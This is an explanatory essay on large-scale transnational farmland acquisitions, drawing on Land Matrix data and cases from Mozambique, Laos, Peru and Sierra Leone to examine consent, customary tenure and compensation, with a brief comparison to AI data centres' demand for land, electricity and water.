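# Lessons from transnational farmland acquisitions for the acquisition of land, energy and water for AI

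## What large-scale land acquisitions are and why they are compared with AI's demand for resources

In a large-scale land acquisition, an investor takes control of a large tract of land from local users by buying it, leasing it or obtaining a concession (a state grant of the right to use land or a resource for a set period). Since about 2000, companies and investment funds have acquired tens of millions of hectares in Africa, Asia, Latin America and eastern Europe, largely to grow export crops such as oil palm, rubber and sugar cane. People already used much of this land for farming, grazing or gathering, often without a registered title.

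The main public record of these deals is the Land Matrix, a database run by a partnership of research institutes, farmers' associations and land organisations. It includes deals of 200 hectares or more. In *Taking stock of the global land rush*, Lay, Anseeuw and colleagues (2021) counted 1,560 concluded farm deals with foreign investors, covering 30 million hectares, an average of about 19,000 hectares each.

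### From scouting to production

Deals vary, but a lease in sub-Saharan Africa often begins with a company choosing a crop and sending people to look for soil, water and a road to a port. The company then approaches the national investment agency, which tries to attract foreign capital and can help with permits and tax exemptions. If the law treats the land as the state's, a ministry grants the lease. Where customary authorities allocate land, as in much of Ghana, the company also needs the agreement of a chief, who may speak for dozens of families with inherited fields. Those families' tenants and the herders who bring cattle through in the dry season also have claims to the land, but they seldom take part in the talks. According to Lay and colleagues, nobody consulted the community in almost 45% of the deals with information on consultation.

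The Land Matrix researchers class a deal as "intended" from the first expression of interest until the parties agree. It becomes "concluded" with an oral agreement, a signed contract or a change of ownership, and "failed" if talks collapse or one side cancels the contract. For concluded deals, the researchers also track whether the investor has begun to prepare the land, brought it into production or abandoned it. Negotiations last 6.6 years on average, though this figure includes some talks that have probably ended without anyone reporting it. But production began in the year of signing in 64% of the deals with known dates.

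Banks and financial investors often wait until a company has secured the land before they release money, so a village may be bargaining with a firm that cannot yet pay for what it promises. Companies also tend to sign for more land than they can plant at first, because rents are low and a second round of negotiations would be expensive. Some governments therefore write planting deadlines into the contract. Ethiopia required one Indian company, Saber Group, to plant a fifth of its 25,000 hectares within a year and the whole area within five, then cancelled the contract in 2015 when the company had not complied.

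### Two owners for the same field

Customary tenure means rights to land based on local custom and use. A family may hold a field because its ancestors cleared it or a chief allocated it, and the neighbours know where the boundary runs. National law may vest the same field in the state. The two claims can coexist for decades without anyone having to choose between them.

*The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a joint study by the UN's food and agriculture agency (FAO), a global land coalition (ILC) and a French research organisation (CIRAD), reports that states legally own more than 64% of the world's land. Yet Indigenous peoples and other customary holders occupy 42% of the world's land and have documented ownership of only 8%. In sub-Saharan Africa, 73% of land is under customary tenure, but just 1% is formally recognised as such.

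FAO, ILC and CIRAD point out that many people in sub-Saharan Africa feel fairly secure on land for which they have no papers. The lack of papers becomes a problem when an outsider asks the ministry who owns the land, because official records list it as state land with no registered holder. A visit or a satellite image may not show that people use the land, since a fallow field looks like bush and a dry-season pasture is empty for most of the year. Households also rely on forest and grassland, which provided 22% to 28% of the income of nearby rural households in surveys that Lay and colleagues cite.

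Much of the supposedly idle land that researchers have checked had users. They mapped 139 deals against land cover and found that 35% were on densely populated, easily accessible cropland. Smallholders, herders or shifting cultivators had used at least part of the site in about 40% of the deals with information on former use. Only 591 of the 1,560 concluded deals have that information, so the share across all deals could be well above or below 40%.

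The overlap takes a different form in Southeast Asia, where a government concession can take in fields that villagers regard as their own. Across eastern and south-eastern Asia, the state holds 51% of land and private owners only 9%. In Laos in 2004, the Sino-Lao Rubber Company obtained a 7,000-hectare concession whose claimed area included 328 hectares that farmers held without formal titles. Village authorities negotiated the claim down to 100 hectares. Indonesia has also long relied on concessions, but Lay and colleagues describe another route there. A village authority first recognises individual claims to communal land, and the individuals then sell their plots to the company, which ends the communal right without the state taking any land.

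In Latin America and the Caribbean, private owners hold 39% of land, and in recorded deals where the land's previous use is known, close to half of the area was already commercial farmland. A buyer there is more likely to deal with a seller who has documents proving ownership. Disputes arise because other people live on the land or have a legal claim to it. In 2007, for example, a palm oil company bought 3,000 hectares in Colombia that peasants were using and had legally claimed, and 123 families were displaced.

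### From food prices to carbon and minerals

Outsiders were taking land on a large scale long before 2000, and *Global land deals* (Wolford, White and colleagues, 2024) places the recent wave in a history that goes back through colonial rule. Acquisitions sped up in the 2000s. Food and fuel prices climbed, with a sharp spike in 2007–08, and investors expected them to stay high. Then the financial crisis hit housing and other markets, and farmland began to look like a safe investment.

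*Rising Global Interest in Farmland* (Deininger, Byerlee and colleagues, 2011), the World Bank's first large study of the rush for farmland, found that investors had announced deals for about 56 million hectares before the end of 2009, more than 70% of it in Africa. Before 2008 the world's farmland had grown by less than 4 million hectares a year, so the announced deals covered as much land as about fourteen years of growth at that rate.

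In the Land Matrix data, the area under concluded farm deals rose from 6.4 million hectares in 2006 to 27.2 million in 2013, then grew by only about 3 million over the next seven years. Lay and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to lower price expectations and partly to policy: Indonesia put a moratorium on forest clearance, several countries restricted land sales to foreigners, and governments lost enthusiasm for first-generation biofuels. Many projects had also been badly conceived. Investors had promoted jatropha, an oilseed shrub, as a fuel crop that would thrive on poor dry land, but about half of the jatropha deals failed.

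Demand has since moved to other uses of land. Kubitza, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale land acquisitions for carbon offsetting*, found 183 concluded deals for carbon projects on 8.8 million hectares by July 2025. On most of this land, the developer acquires control of a forest, commits to preventing its clearance and sells credits for the emissions avoided. The paper's total for farming is still around 30 million hectares.

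Energy and mining may turn out to be larger than either. Land Matrix's *Whose land, whose transition?* (November 2026) estimates the potential footprint of renewable energy and transition-mineral projects at 328 million hectares, an area the size of India. This figure is not comparable with the 30 million hectares of farm deals, because it includes speculative claims and exploration permits, and about 80% of it belongs to projects that are still only intended.

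### How the Land Matrix counts, and what it misses

By August 2020 the Land Matrix had recorded 1,865 transnational farm deals with a combined size of 33 million hectares. The total includes deals that were still under negotiation or had failed, while concluded contracts covered 30 million hectares.

To enter the database, a deal must date from 2000 or later and transfer rights to use, control or own at least 200 hectares in a low- or middle-income country. The researchers also need the name of at least one investor, one source, and a figure for the intended, contracted or operating area. They get this information from companies, governments, news reports, academic studies and local organisations. Regional partners collect much of it, so coverage is best where they have contacts. Lay and colleagues suspect substantial gaps in India, China and all of Central Asia, among other places.

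The largest omission from the Land Matrix data is domestic investors. *LM Database Introduction / Read First*, Land Matrix's note for people who download the data, states that the team has aimed for a complete count only of transnational farming and forestry deals, and that its newer work on wind, solar and carbon projects is unfinished. The Centre for Development and Environment in Bern, one of the partners, adds that there is no comprehensive record of deals below 200 hectares either. It mentions Indonesia and Brazil as countries whose own agribusiness firms drive a good deal of deforestation. Wolford and colleagues describe the kind of village land purchases that this leaves out, in which businesspeople and civil servants from the cities buy modest holdings one at a time, with a cumulative effect similar to that of a single large concession.

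The data's other weakness is its coverage of failed deals. The 2021 data included 253 failed or abandoned deals, but researchers may never hear of a company that scouts an area, makes promises to a village and leaves. Failed deals can have lasting effects. In Ghana, investors abandoned more than 21 biofuel projects covering some 482,000 hectares but still hold the leases on most of that land, even though local people have resumed farming parts of it.

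Totals also depend on the date and which deals are counted, which explains much of the confusion in press coverage. Down To Earth's *Land grabbing intensity doubled in last four years, says report* gave 42.2 million hectares from the second Land Matrix report, a figure that covers all concluded deals, including those not for farming. FAO, ILC and CIRAD use 26.7 million hectares for farmland, which seems to come from an older extract of the same database. The figure of 30 million hectares is probably best treated as a minimum for land under contract to foreign farm investors. It is a poor measure of how much land local people have lost, because investors have left a large part of the contracted area unplanted and domestic buyers have taken land that nobody has counted.

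### The World Bank and its critics

The early argument about the land rush was about what outside money would do for places with low farm yields. Deininger and Byerlee's team classified countries by how much suitable land was available and by their yield gap, the difference between what farmers harvest and what the land could produce. A country with plenty of land and a wide gap looked like a good candidate for outside capital. Investors and host governments promised jobs, local industry, schools and roads. The team's World Bank study was more guarded. PROFOR, a forestry programme that helped to fund the study, summarised the evidence from 14 countries as "a mixed picture".

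Opponents of the deals feared dispossession. In 2008 the activist group GRAIN raised the alarm when it gathered press reports of land deals and the protests that often followed them, and it coined the phrase "global land grab". In 2010 a group of scholars founded the Land Deal Politics Initiative, partly in reaction to the World Bank's study. Wolford and colleagues, who include the initiative's founders, recall reading the study as support for handing "idle" or "under-performing" land to investors. They called the deals "the new enclosures", after the fencing-off of common land in England.

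The findings on previous users suggest that the critics were closer to the truth about idle land, but their picture of the rush has also needed correction. Wolford and colleagues now write that the old story of foreign companies seizing vast areas of Africa has given way to a more complicated one, in which many of the most spectacular deals came to nothing. Lay and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the deals had mostly not delivered the hoped-for development. The argument has since resumed over carbon. In Mongabay's *From land acquisitions to local ownership* (2026), Land Matrix researchers responded to a more hostile report from GRAIN by saying that they distinguish between types of carbon project to reduce harm, and that this does not mean they endorse offsetting.

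### Why AI invites the comparison

AI companies also need large sites with access to power and water. A hyperscale data centre, a very large computing site, typically draws tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt of power. One that drew a gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 800,000 American homes.

An AI data centre's site would be small by the standards of the land rush, more likely hundreds of hectares than tens of thousands. The closer parallel may be its use of the electricity grid and the local water supply. Households and farmers depend on both, but most of them own no share that they could refuse to sell, so their position is something like that of a herder on state land. Companies often obtain land, electricity and water through public bodies such as planning authorities, water agencies, utility regulators and sometimes ministries with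 land to lease. As with farmland, the government that is trying to attract the investor may also decide how much weight to give existing users' claims.

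## How consent is asked for, and who gives it

Consultation means informing existing land users about a deal and hearing their views, but the investor or the state can go ahead whatever they say. Free, prior and informed consent lets them stop the deal by refusing. They must be able to decide without pressure, with full information, and before the deal is settled. Companies and officials often treat consultation as consent by holding a meeting and then reporting that the village agreed.

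### The legal sources and whom they cover

The main binding treaty is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which came into force in 1991 and covers Indigenous and tribal peoples. Governments that ratify it must consult these peoples in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement. They must seek consent mainly when they want to relocate people, and even then they can go ahead without it after following set legal procedures. Swartz, writing for the Indigenous rights group Cultural Survival, explains that states have a year to bring their laws into line and must then report to the ILO, which reviews them periodically.

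Twenty-four states were parties to the *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of them are in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Peru and Colombia. Africa, where investors had announced most of their early farmland deals, has only one party, the Central African Republic. Nepal is the only party in Asia. The treaty therefore does not bind Mozambique, Cambodia or Indonesia.

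The UN General Assembly's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies to Indigenous peoples everywhere, but it is not a treaty. Article 10 forbids relocation without consent. Article 32 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before approving a project that affects their land, which a government can read as a duty only to seek consent. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, takes a stricter view in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). It considers consent necessary whenever a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on people's lives or land.

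Neither text protects farmers who hold land by custom but do not count as Indigenous. Mozambique has no legal category of Indigenous peoples, as Chambers' *Mining 2025* (2025) notes, so villagers there depend on the national land and mining laws. Some carbon and palm oil standards call for companies to seek consent from a wider group, and Sierra Leone enacted a broader consent right in 2022.

### What each word requires

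Agreement is free if nobody has intimidated, coerced or manipulated people to get it. The UN Expert Mechanism adds that people should choose their own representatives, help decide how and where the talks take place, and keep their access to public services throughout. Armed police at a meeting would make a free answer unlikely, even if they said nothing. In Cameroon, police arrested some villagers who protested against the plantation company SG Sustainable Oils.

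Poverty creates a softer kind of pressure to consent. *Mozambique's legal framework for access to natural resources* (Tanner and Baleira 2006), a study for the UN's food and agriculture agency, found that investors were quick to promise jobs in places where few people had ever earned a wage. An offer of work is not coercion, but it makes a deal harder to refuse, and villagers have no easy way to check whether the jobs will come.

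Consent is prior if it is sought before anyone makes a decision that lets the project proceed. People should be involved while the plans can still change, and they need time to discuss them among themselves. A company that arrives with a signed lease is too late to seek prior consent. In one Nigerian case that Lay and colleagues describe, villagers first heard of a sugar cane plantation when surveyors arrived on their communal land. They formed an association and went to the High Court of Jigawa State, which in 2017 ordered the investor and the state government to stop encroaching further.

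The Mozambican government planned to move more than a thousand families out of the Limpopo national park and promised them houses and grazing land at a new site. According to The Independent, it then gave a huge tract of the same land to a biofuels company, ProCana. In November 2026, allAfrica's *Mozambique* reported that over 500 households in the southern province of Gaza had accused the government of destroying 510 hectares of their fields without consultation. The land was for a housing programme, and local sources said that formal use rights covered parts of it.

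For consent to be informed, people need to know how large the project is, how fast it will proceed, what harm it could do, whether the land would be usable again afterwards and what they would receive in return. The UN Expert Mechanism expects them to get this information in a language they understand, along with money or training if their representatives need help with technical questions. An untranslated contract does not meet this standard. In the Cameroonian case, chiefs signed a contract they did not understand, and the company used it as proof that it had consulted the community.

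Even with translation, communities have far less expertise than companies. Natural Justice's *A Nova Lei de Petróleos de Moçambique* (2026), a guide to Mozambique's new petroleum law, welcomes binding agreements between companies and communities but warns that such agreements can still be unfair. Companies have lawyers, technical specialists and time, which communities usually lack.

Consent is an explicit statement of agreement by people who could have refused. It should cover each phase of a project, and the parties should set dates for reviewing it. Attending a meeting is not enough, though courts and officials sometimes give it weight. In a 2017 case about a Sami reindeer herder, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of the state's position, even though the parliament had not consented. The UN Expert Mechanism fears that rulings like this will discourage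 Indigenous peoples from taking part, since their presence may later count against them.

### How many deals had consent

The Land Matrix has information on consultation for just over 250 deals. Lay and colleagues report that free, prior and informed consent was recorded in 15% of these, while almost 45% had no consultation and the remaining 40% or so had limited consultation.

These figures cover only roughly one in seven deals in the database. If exactly 250 deals had information and all were among the 1,560 concluded deals, about 38 would have recorded consent. The true share of concluded deals with consent could then be anywhere from 2%, if none of the others had it, to 86%, if all of them did. By the same arithmetic, the share with no consultation could be anywhere from 7% to 91%.

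The ends of those ranges are implausible, but it is hard to tell which way the missing deals would move the figures. Journalists and campaigners tend to investigate disputes, which would make consultation look rarer than it is. But companies have good reason to publicise consent when they obtain it, and deals that no outsider has visited may have involved no meeting at all, which would make consultation look more common than it is.

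A later study of Africa had the same problem. According to CIRAD's *78% of land deals do not comply with international land tenure policy* (2022), Land Matrix researchers collected 730 deals, dropped 190 for lack of data, scored the other 540 against international guidelines on land tenure and rated 78% of those as unsatisfactory. The score combines land rights, human rights and environmental protection, so it does not measure consultation alone, but one of the researchers, Ward Anseeuw, described consultation as "at best sketchy, at worst non-existent".

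The 15% figure also depends on what counted as consent in the original report. A file can record a consultation that hardly took place. The best evidence of this comes from Mozambique.

### A community consultation in Mozambique

The state owns all land in Mozambique, and people and companies hold rights to use it, known as DUATs. The World Bank lists three ways to acquire one: occupation by a local community under customary law, at least ten years of use in good faith without objection, or a grant from the state. Because the community's right is valid without a document, officials must ask the community whether the land is occupied when an investor applies for a grant.

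If villagers say the land is occupied and refuse to give it up, the investor has to look elsewhere. If they say it is occupied but are willing to part with it, they can negotiate terms. If they say it is unoccupied, the state can allocate it without any deal. In law, "occupied" covers much more than houses and fields, but Tanner and Baleira found that many villagers did not fully understand their rights.

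The two researchers and their fieldworkers drew a random sample of 260 applications from land registry files in seven provinces, including applications from domestic investors and for small sites. Because they sampled only cases where officials had recorded a consultation, their study describes how consultations worked but cannot estimate how often investors skipped them.

The vast majority of consultations consisted of one meeting. Few villagers attended, the chief's opinion nearly always prevailed, and women rarely signed the minutes. Some files contained descriptions of farm plots but listed the land as unoccupied. Others included villagers' requests in one part of the form but omitted them from the final agreement. Officials had 90 days to process an application, and the land registry seemed to count a meeting as a consultation only if it ended in agreement. Tanner and Baleira concluded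 that most of the consultations were, strictly speaking, illegal.

Investors' promises were usually vague. Investors promised jobs in 91 agreements, mostly without specifying how many or at what wage, and a school, well or other building in 39. "Good relations" came up 82 times. Only four agreements gave the community a financial share in the project.

In one of the better cases, an investor wanted to build a tourist resort on 20 hectares of beachfront in Inhambane province. The site was valuable, though only a tenth of the minimum size for inclusion in the Land Matrix. The consultation took about an hour and a half on a single day. Nineteen community members attended, along with traditional leaders, the local government head and officials representing the district administrator and the agriculture department.

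The investor agreed to pay 69 rights holders a total of US$16,000 to $20,000, mainly for their coconut trees. Only 19 community members attended the meeting, so at least 50 of those rights holders were absent. The investor also promised 130 seasonal jobs during construction, 30 permanent jobs later, a school, a crèche and a first-aid post. When the fieldworker visited, the investor had paid two-thirds of the money and hired 12 local people, but had not started on the school or the other facilities.

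Relations were still good, and the villagers thought it too early to judge the outcome. They told the fieldworker that consultation helped to identify the legitimate owners, but also that they "always lose their land in return for false promises". A nearby community had already learned to insist on 60% of its payment up front.

These files are two decades old. President Daniel Chapo has since proposed at a national land forum making it illegal to grant land rights without consulting the community, Club of Mozambique reported. The cabinet approved a draft land law in October 2025 and planned to send it to parliament. A ban would help where officials skip the consultation, but it would do less to stop them from recording a 90-minute meeting with 19 people as one.

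### Plantations in Laos and Indonesia, and wells in Peru

In Laos, the village authorities who bargained with the Sino-Lao Rubber Company got it to give up more than two-thirds of the farmers' fields it had claimed, a better result than most of the Mozambican villages achieved. But the concession remained and still included the rest of those fields. Lay and colleagues cite a retrospective household survey in which the number of households that felt insecure about their land rose by 27% from 2005 to 2016, although the concession may not have been the only cause.

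When Indonesian palm oil companies buy communal land plot by plot from individuals, every seller may sign willingly, but the village never decides as a whole whether to give up the land. If the villagers are Indigenous, this conflicts with the UN Expert Mechanism's view that consent belongs to the group and individual members cannot exercise it. Buying from individuals also gives a great deal of power, and an opportunity for corruption, to the village authority that recognises their claims.

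The Peruvian state drilled wells in the highlands above the coastal city of Tacna without consulting the Aymara community there, and the wetlands where families grazed their llamas and alpacas dried out. One of the herders, Ángela Poma Poma, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 2009 that Peru had violated her rights. The Committee held that the community's participation in such decisions must be effective, which required its consent.

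Peru passed a prior consultation law in 2011, but the responsible state agency makes the final decision if the talks end without agreement. Colombia's Constitutional Court has gone further, requiring consent if a project would displace an Indigenous people, store toxic waste on their land or threaten their existence as a group.

### Who can agree for a group

Negotiating with a chief is quick, and in some places custom gives the chief authority over land, but a chief may have no right to give the land away. In Mozambique, all members of a community hold its land right jointly, and the land regulations require consultation with them on major decisions. Tanner and Baleira nevertheless found that the national land agency thought it enough to talk to "community authorities". Some of these leaders did not belong to the community that held the land, and many also collected taxes and dealt with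 crime for the state. Chiefs may also gain privately from a deal. In Ghana, people lost trust in customary institutions after chiefs leased land to outside investors.

Requiring a signature from every household would include more people, but the person who signs is often a man. A husband who signs for the household may give up a field that his wife farms or the woodland where she collects fuel. In much of rural Mozambique, women have land through a husband or male relative and risk losing it when he dies. Across sub-Saharan Africa, 48% of women surveyed said they would feel insecure about their land or home if they were widowed or divorced.

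A different weakness of majority votes is that they give everyone equal weight, even when some people would lose much more than others. Suppose a village has 200 farming households and 15 herding households, and an investor wants only the dry-season pasture. If every farming household votes yes and every herding household votes no, the deal has 93% support, but the herders bear almost the whole loss. Herders who come through for only a few months a year may not be there to vote.

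Tenants and migrants have even less say if only landowners can consent. In Sierra Leone, a large sugar cane project registered customary land to make people's rights more secure. According to Lay and colleagues, registration strengthened the position of recognised landowners, made it harder for women, young people and migrants to get land, and fuelled conflict.

Investors have a legitimate worry about late claims. In Inhambane, people sometimes claimed a share after an agreement had been made, citing family ties to the area, and the resulting disputes could block a project. The resort's investor held back part of the payment for this reason. An early map of who uses the land, and in which season, would protect both sides.

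Since no single voting rule solves all of these problems, it seems sensible to let the group follow its own procedures for the main decision and to require separate agreement from anyone who would lose a distinct use of the land, such as the herders in the example. Women and tenants may need their own meetings, because they might not contradict a chief or landlord in public. The UN Expert Mechanism recommends a written record that includes dissenting and conditional views, which would make it harder for a company to present a divided village as unanimous.

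A palm oil project in Gabon came closer to this than most. The company, Olam, agreed on a consultation procedure with community representatives and worked with them to establish who was entitled to compensation. It later built or refurbished 14 schools and drilled 60 village wells. Lay and colleagues count this as a case of free, prior and informed consent. The schools and wells are evidence of a better bargain, but they don't show whether the villages could have refused the project.

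### Could a few people block wide benefits?

A serious objection to giving every landholder a right to refuse is that one family could block a project that would benefit many others. Suppose a plantation would employ 500 people and needs one continuous block of land. A family in the middle could refuse to leave, or demand a very high price, and the other villagers would lose the chance of a job. The objection is weaker against collective consent, because the community decides as one body and a single family may not be able to stop the project. But a whole village could still block a road or reservoir that would benefit a much larger population.

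Lawmakers can prevent a lone holdout from blocking a project by setting a threshold, as India did when it required the consent of 70% to 80% of affected families for certain projects. A high threshold protects most people from a bad deal, but it does not protect a small group with unusually large losses, such as the herders, unless that group has a separate vote or a guarantee of equivalent land.

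A refusal may be a request for better terms. The UN Expert Mechanism notes that people may withhold consent until someone corrects a faulty process, or to propose a different plan. Even the limited bargaining in Laos moved a boundary, and the Inhambane community's demand for 60% in advance did not stop the investment. People who cannot refuse have little to bargain with, so the right to refuse can improve a deal even when it doesn't stop the project.

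The investor can also go elsewhere, which is the assumption behind Mozambican law. This is often realistic for plantations, because companies tend to sign for more land than they can plant at first and may lose little by leaving out one village's fields. It is much less realistic for a mine or a dam, which has to be built where the ore or the river is.

That leaves projects with large public benefits and no good alternative site. The UN Expert Mechanism suggests that arguing over whether Indigenous peoples have a "veto" undermines the idea of consent. This seems evasive, since people who can never stop a project have only a right to be consulted. Canada's Supreme Court gave a clearer answer in a 2014 case that the Tsilhqot'in Nation brought against British Columbia. Once a court has recognised an Indigenous group's title to land, the government can override a refusal only if it has properly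 consulted the group, has a compelling public purpose and does no more harm than necessary. It also must not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits.

The government bears the burden of proof, and a promise of profits or tax revenue should not be enough to meet it. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, has argued that commercial gain and revenue alone are not a valid public objective. An ordinary export plantation would be unlikely to pass this test, but a reservoir for a city might.

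No one knows how often refusals have blocked worthwhile projects. Mozambique's land registry might have provided some evidence, but it kept no separate record of consultations, so Tanner and Baleira could not readily compare the communities that refused with those that agreed.

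## How compensation is calculated and what it leaves out

When villagers give up land, willingly or not, investors and governments usually base compensation on the land's market value, the cost of replacing it, a price for each crop and tree, an annual rent, or an exchange for other land. Many deals combine several methods. Each method has gaps that can leave a family poorer even if the investor pays everything it promised.

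### Market value, and India's attempt to correct it

Market value is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Valuers usually estimate it from recent sales of similar plots nearby, which works badly where people inherit land and seldom sell it. In the provinces of Sierra Leone, foreign companies can only lease land, for up to 50 years at a time. Without sales to compare, officials may use a recommended rate or the rate other investors pay, neither of which necessarily reflects what the land produces. *Who is benefitting?* (Baxter 2013), a study for campaign groups and church charities, found that one palm oil company in Sierra Leone paid an annual rent of $2 a hectare and another paid $12.50.

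Even where land is sold regularly, the market price understates what most owners would lose. The people who sell are mainly those who value their land least. A farmer who turned down the going price last year would lose more than that price if the state took the field today. The market price also leaves out the cost of moving and any share in the profit from the new use.

India's land acquisition act of 2013 tries to correct for this with a formula:

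Compensation = 2 × (m × V + A)

The owner receives 2 × (m × V + A), where V is the market value of the land, A is the value of the buildings, trees and crops on it, and m is a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 in towns and between 1 and 2 in the countryside, rising with distance from a town. The formula doubles the sum to include the solatium, an added payment of 100% because the owner has no choice about selling. If a rural plot is worth 1 million rupees, its trees are worth 200,000 and the multiplier is 2, the owner gets 4.4 million rupees.

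Buyers and sellers in India often register a price below the true one to save tax, and the multiplier partly makes up for this. If registered prices are half the true ones, a multiplier of 2 only restores the market value, and the solatium is all the owner gets above it. If they are a quarter, the multiplier and solatium together only bring the payment up to market value.

The formula also pays only owners, but the act provides separate help for other affected families, including tenants and labourers who have depended mainly on the land for three years. They can receive a job, 500,000 rupees or 20 years of monthly payments that rise with prices.

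### Replacement cost and a price for each tree

Replacement cost is the cost of obtaining equivalent land and assets, including the costs of moving. It works well for a house, which a builder can price, but for land it depends on someone nearby having a field to sell. Suppose 100 families each receive enough to buy a hectare at last year's price, but the district has only 30 hectares for sale. Most of the families will find that the price has risen or the land has been sold. They may be unable to replace shared pasture and woodland at any price.

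A family that loses a mature tree, such as an oil palm, can replace it only with a seedling, so the full cost includes the harvests missed while the seedling grows. Companies often pay a flat sum per tree instead.

Addax Bioenergy, part of a Swiss-based energy group, drew up a price list for 59 kinds of crop and tree when it leased land near Makeni in northern Sierra Leone to grow sugar cane for ethanol. According to *Agricultural investment and rural transformation* (Fielding, Davis and colleagues, 2015), the company paid about $3,800 for 113 cultivated fields in its 2010 pilot phase, or $34 a field. It paid another $7,000 for 683 trees that stood in the way of its infrastructure, or $10 a tree.

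Baxter compared the rates on Addax's list with the value of what the trees produced. The company paid $7.71 for a wild oil palm that produced about $19 worth of oil a year, and $13.21 for an improved variety that produced about $55 worth. The payments equaled less than five months' output for the wild palm and less than three months' for the improved one.

Baxter put the wild palm's output over 30 years at $577. This overstates the loss because it leaves out the work of harvesting and pressing and does not discount future income. But even with a 10% discount rate and costs equal to three-quarters of the oil's value, the tree would be worth about $45, nearly six times the payment.

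DAI's *Investing, Leasing Land, and Compensating Landowners* states that the government set the compensation rates. The consultant who wrote it had also presented the project to the World Bank on Addax's behalf. Baxter found no binding national list of rates, only an incomplete one that the agriculture ministry had compiled for a mining project, which priced a wild palm at $5.80. Addax paid more than that, so it seems to have improved on the official prices, but those prices were far below what the trees were worth.

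Compensation based on lists like these also depends on what is growing on the day of the count. A field that a farmer is resting for a future harvest may have no crop on it that day. Baxter's interviewees regarded fallow bush as their most serious loss after the upland farms where they grew rice and vegetables.

### What 50 years of rent is worth

Addax's main continuing payment was an annual rent. To compare a rent with a lump sum or with lost farm income, economists convert it into a present value, the amount of money today that would be worth as much as the whole series of payments. For a fixed rent R at the end of each year for T years, with a discount rate r, the formula is:

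PV = R × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

Suppose the rent is $12 a hectare per year for 50 years and the discount rate is 10%. The term (1 + r)^−T is about 0.0085, so the present value is 12 × 0.9915 / 0.1, or about $119. The last 25 years of rent contribute only about $10 of this. The right to get the land back is also worth little today, since a hectare worth $1,000 in 50 years would add less than $9.

The total depends heavily on the discount rate. The same rent is worth $219 at 5% and $60 at 20%, which may be a realistic rate for a family that borrows from moneylenders. But a higher rate also shrinks the present value of the farm income the family gives up, so if rent and income are both constant from year to year, the ratio of their present values stays the same.

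Baxter's figures allow a rough comparison with that income. Before the leases, average annual sales of palm oil, cassava, rice and oilseeds added up to $840 for someone who sold all four. Fielding and colleagues report that households near Makeni typically had access to more than 8 hectares, including fallow. Spread over 8 hectares, $840 is $105 a hectare a year, with a present value of about $1,040. Even if farming costs took half of that, the loss would be about $520 a hectare, more than four times the value of the rent.

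This is only an illustration, because Baxter interviewed just 12 people across three leases, all recalling incomes from before a disputed project. The sales figures also leave out the food that families grew and ate, which would make the loss larger. At the prices Baxter recorded, the $7.90 a hectare that Addax's landowners received each year would buy about 34 cups of rice. At one cup per person per day, that would feed a family of seven for less than five days.

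Inflation widens the gap, because farm income tends to rise with food prices and a fixed rent does not. At 8% inflation, a fixed rent loses half its purchasing power in about nine years and about 98% by year 50. If the 10% discount rate already allows for 8% inflation, a $12 rent that rose with prices would be worth about $389 today, compared with $119 for a fixed rent. Indexing the rent to inflation could therefore matter more to landowners than doubling the initial rent.

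Addax set its rent in dollars, which protected landowners against a fall in the local currency but not against inflation in the dollar. Sierra Leonean law provides for a rent review every seven years. The review helps only if rent can rise as fast as prices, but the palm oil company Socfin's lease capped each increase at 17.5%, or about 2.3% a year.

### Who received Addax's rent

Addax signed 50-year leases with three chiefdom councils in April 2010. A 2009 draft of Addax Bioenergy's *Land Lease Agreement* gave the company an option on 21 more years. The rent was $3.60 an acre, or $8.90 a hectare. In *Addax Bioenergy sugarcane ethanol project in Makeni, Sierra Leone*, a lawyer's audit of the lease, Conteh points out that the company adopted the government's recommended rate for farmland, which suggests that landowners had no say in it. The landowners had a law firm in the talks, but Addax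 paid its fees.

Under Sierra Leonean law, landowners were not parties to the lease. They got half the rent, while the chiefdom and the district council got 20% each and the national government 10%. Addax objected to leaving the owners out, so it offered them another $3.46 a hectare if they signed an "acknowledgement agreement" that recognised the lease. This raised their share of the total to 64%. The 2019 draft of a new lease kept the same proportions.

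| Dollars per hectare per year | 2010 lease | 2019 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners, from the lease rent | 4.45 | 5.00 |
| Landowners, direct payment | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| Chiefdom and district council | 3.56 | 4.00 |
| National government | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Total (rounded) | 12.35 | 14.00 |

Families had their own contracts for the direct payments but no choice about the lease. Sierra Express Media reported that one chiefdom council had already leased out all 2,796 acres of the village of Masethele. Under the 2009 draft, officials were to consider the direct payments when they reviewed the rent, so the extra money could have limited later increases.

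People involved in the project describe it more favourably. In *Implementing a large land based investment in Sierra Leone*, Sandstrom and English call it "a sustainable model in the making", and DAI reports that Addax paid rent directly to landowners and gained the communities' trust. Fielding and colleagues confirm the rent figures and the detailed mapping of family boundaries, which Addax needed because there was no land registry. Their study is more independent, though the Swedish aid agency funded it and a Swedish state investment fund held shares in the project.

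Only part of the rent was paid directly, since 36% of the total went to public bodies. The claim about trust is also hard to reconcile with *The owners change, grievances remain* (Saffa 2020), a report for a Sierra Leonean campaign network and a Swiss church charity. Saffa writes that communities first saw the signed lease in 2018, eight years after it took effect. Another source, mentioned in the Land Matrix record of the deal, states that the communities had access to a draft for a year.

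### When the project shrank and changed hands

Addax had deliberately leased more land than it expected to need, 52,000 hectares for about 10,000 hectares of cane. By late 2014 it had given back all but 23,800 hectares, and rent ended on the land it returned. But under the draft lease the company could still cross that land and run pipes and other services through it, and Conteh argued that Addax should pay for this.

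The factory started up in 2014, the year Ebola reached Sierra Leone and most of the contractors left. In June 2015 Addax announced that it would scale down. The next year it sold three-quarters of the business to a holding company that belonged to Sunbird Bioenergy Africa and an investment firm. In 2019 Browns Investments, part of a Sri Lankan conglomerate, bought control. Saffa calculates from the sale price that the company's equity was then worth about $60 million, down from $150 million in 2011.

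The landowners remained bound by the lease through both sales. The draft required the chiefdom council's consent if the company transferred the lease itself. But a sale of shares leaves the same company as tenant, so the clause would have given the landowners little protection.

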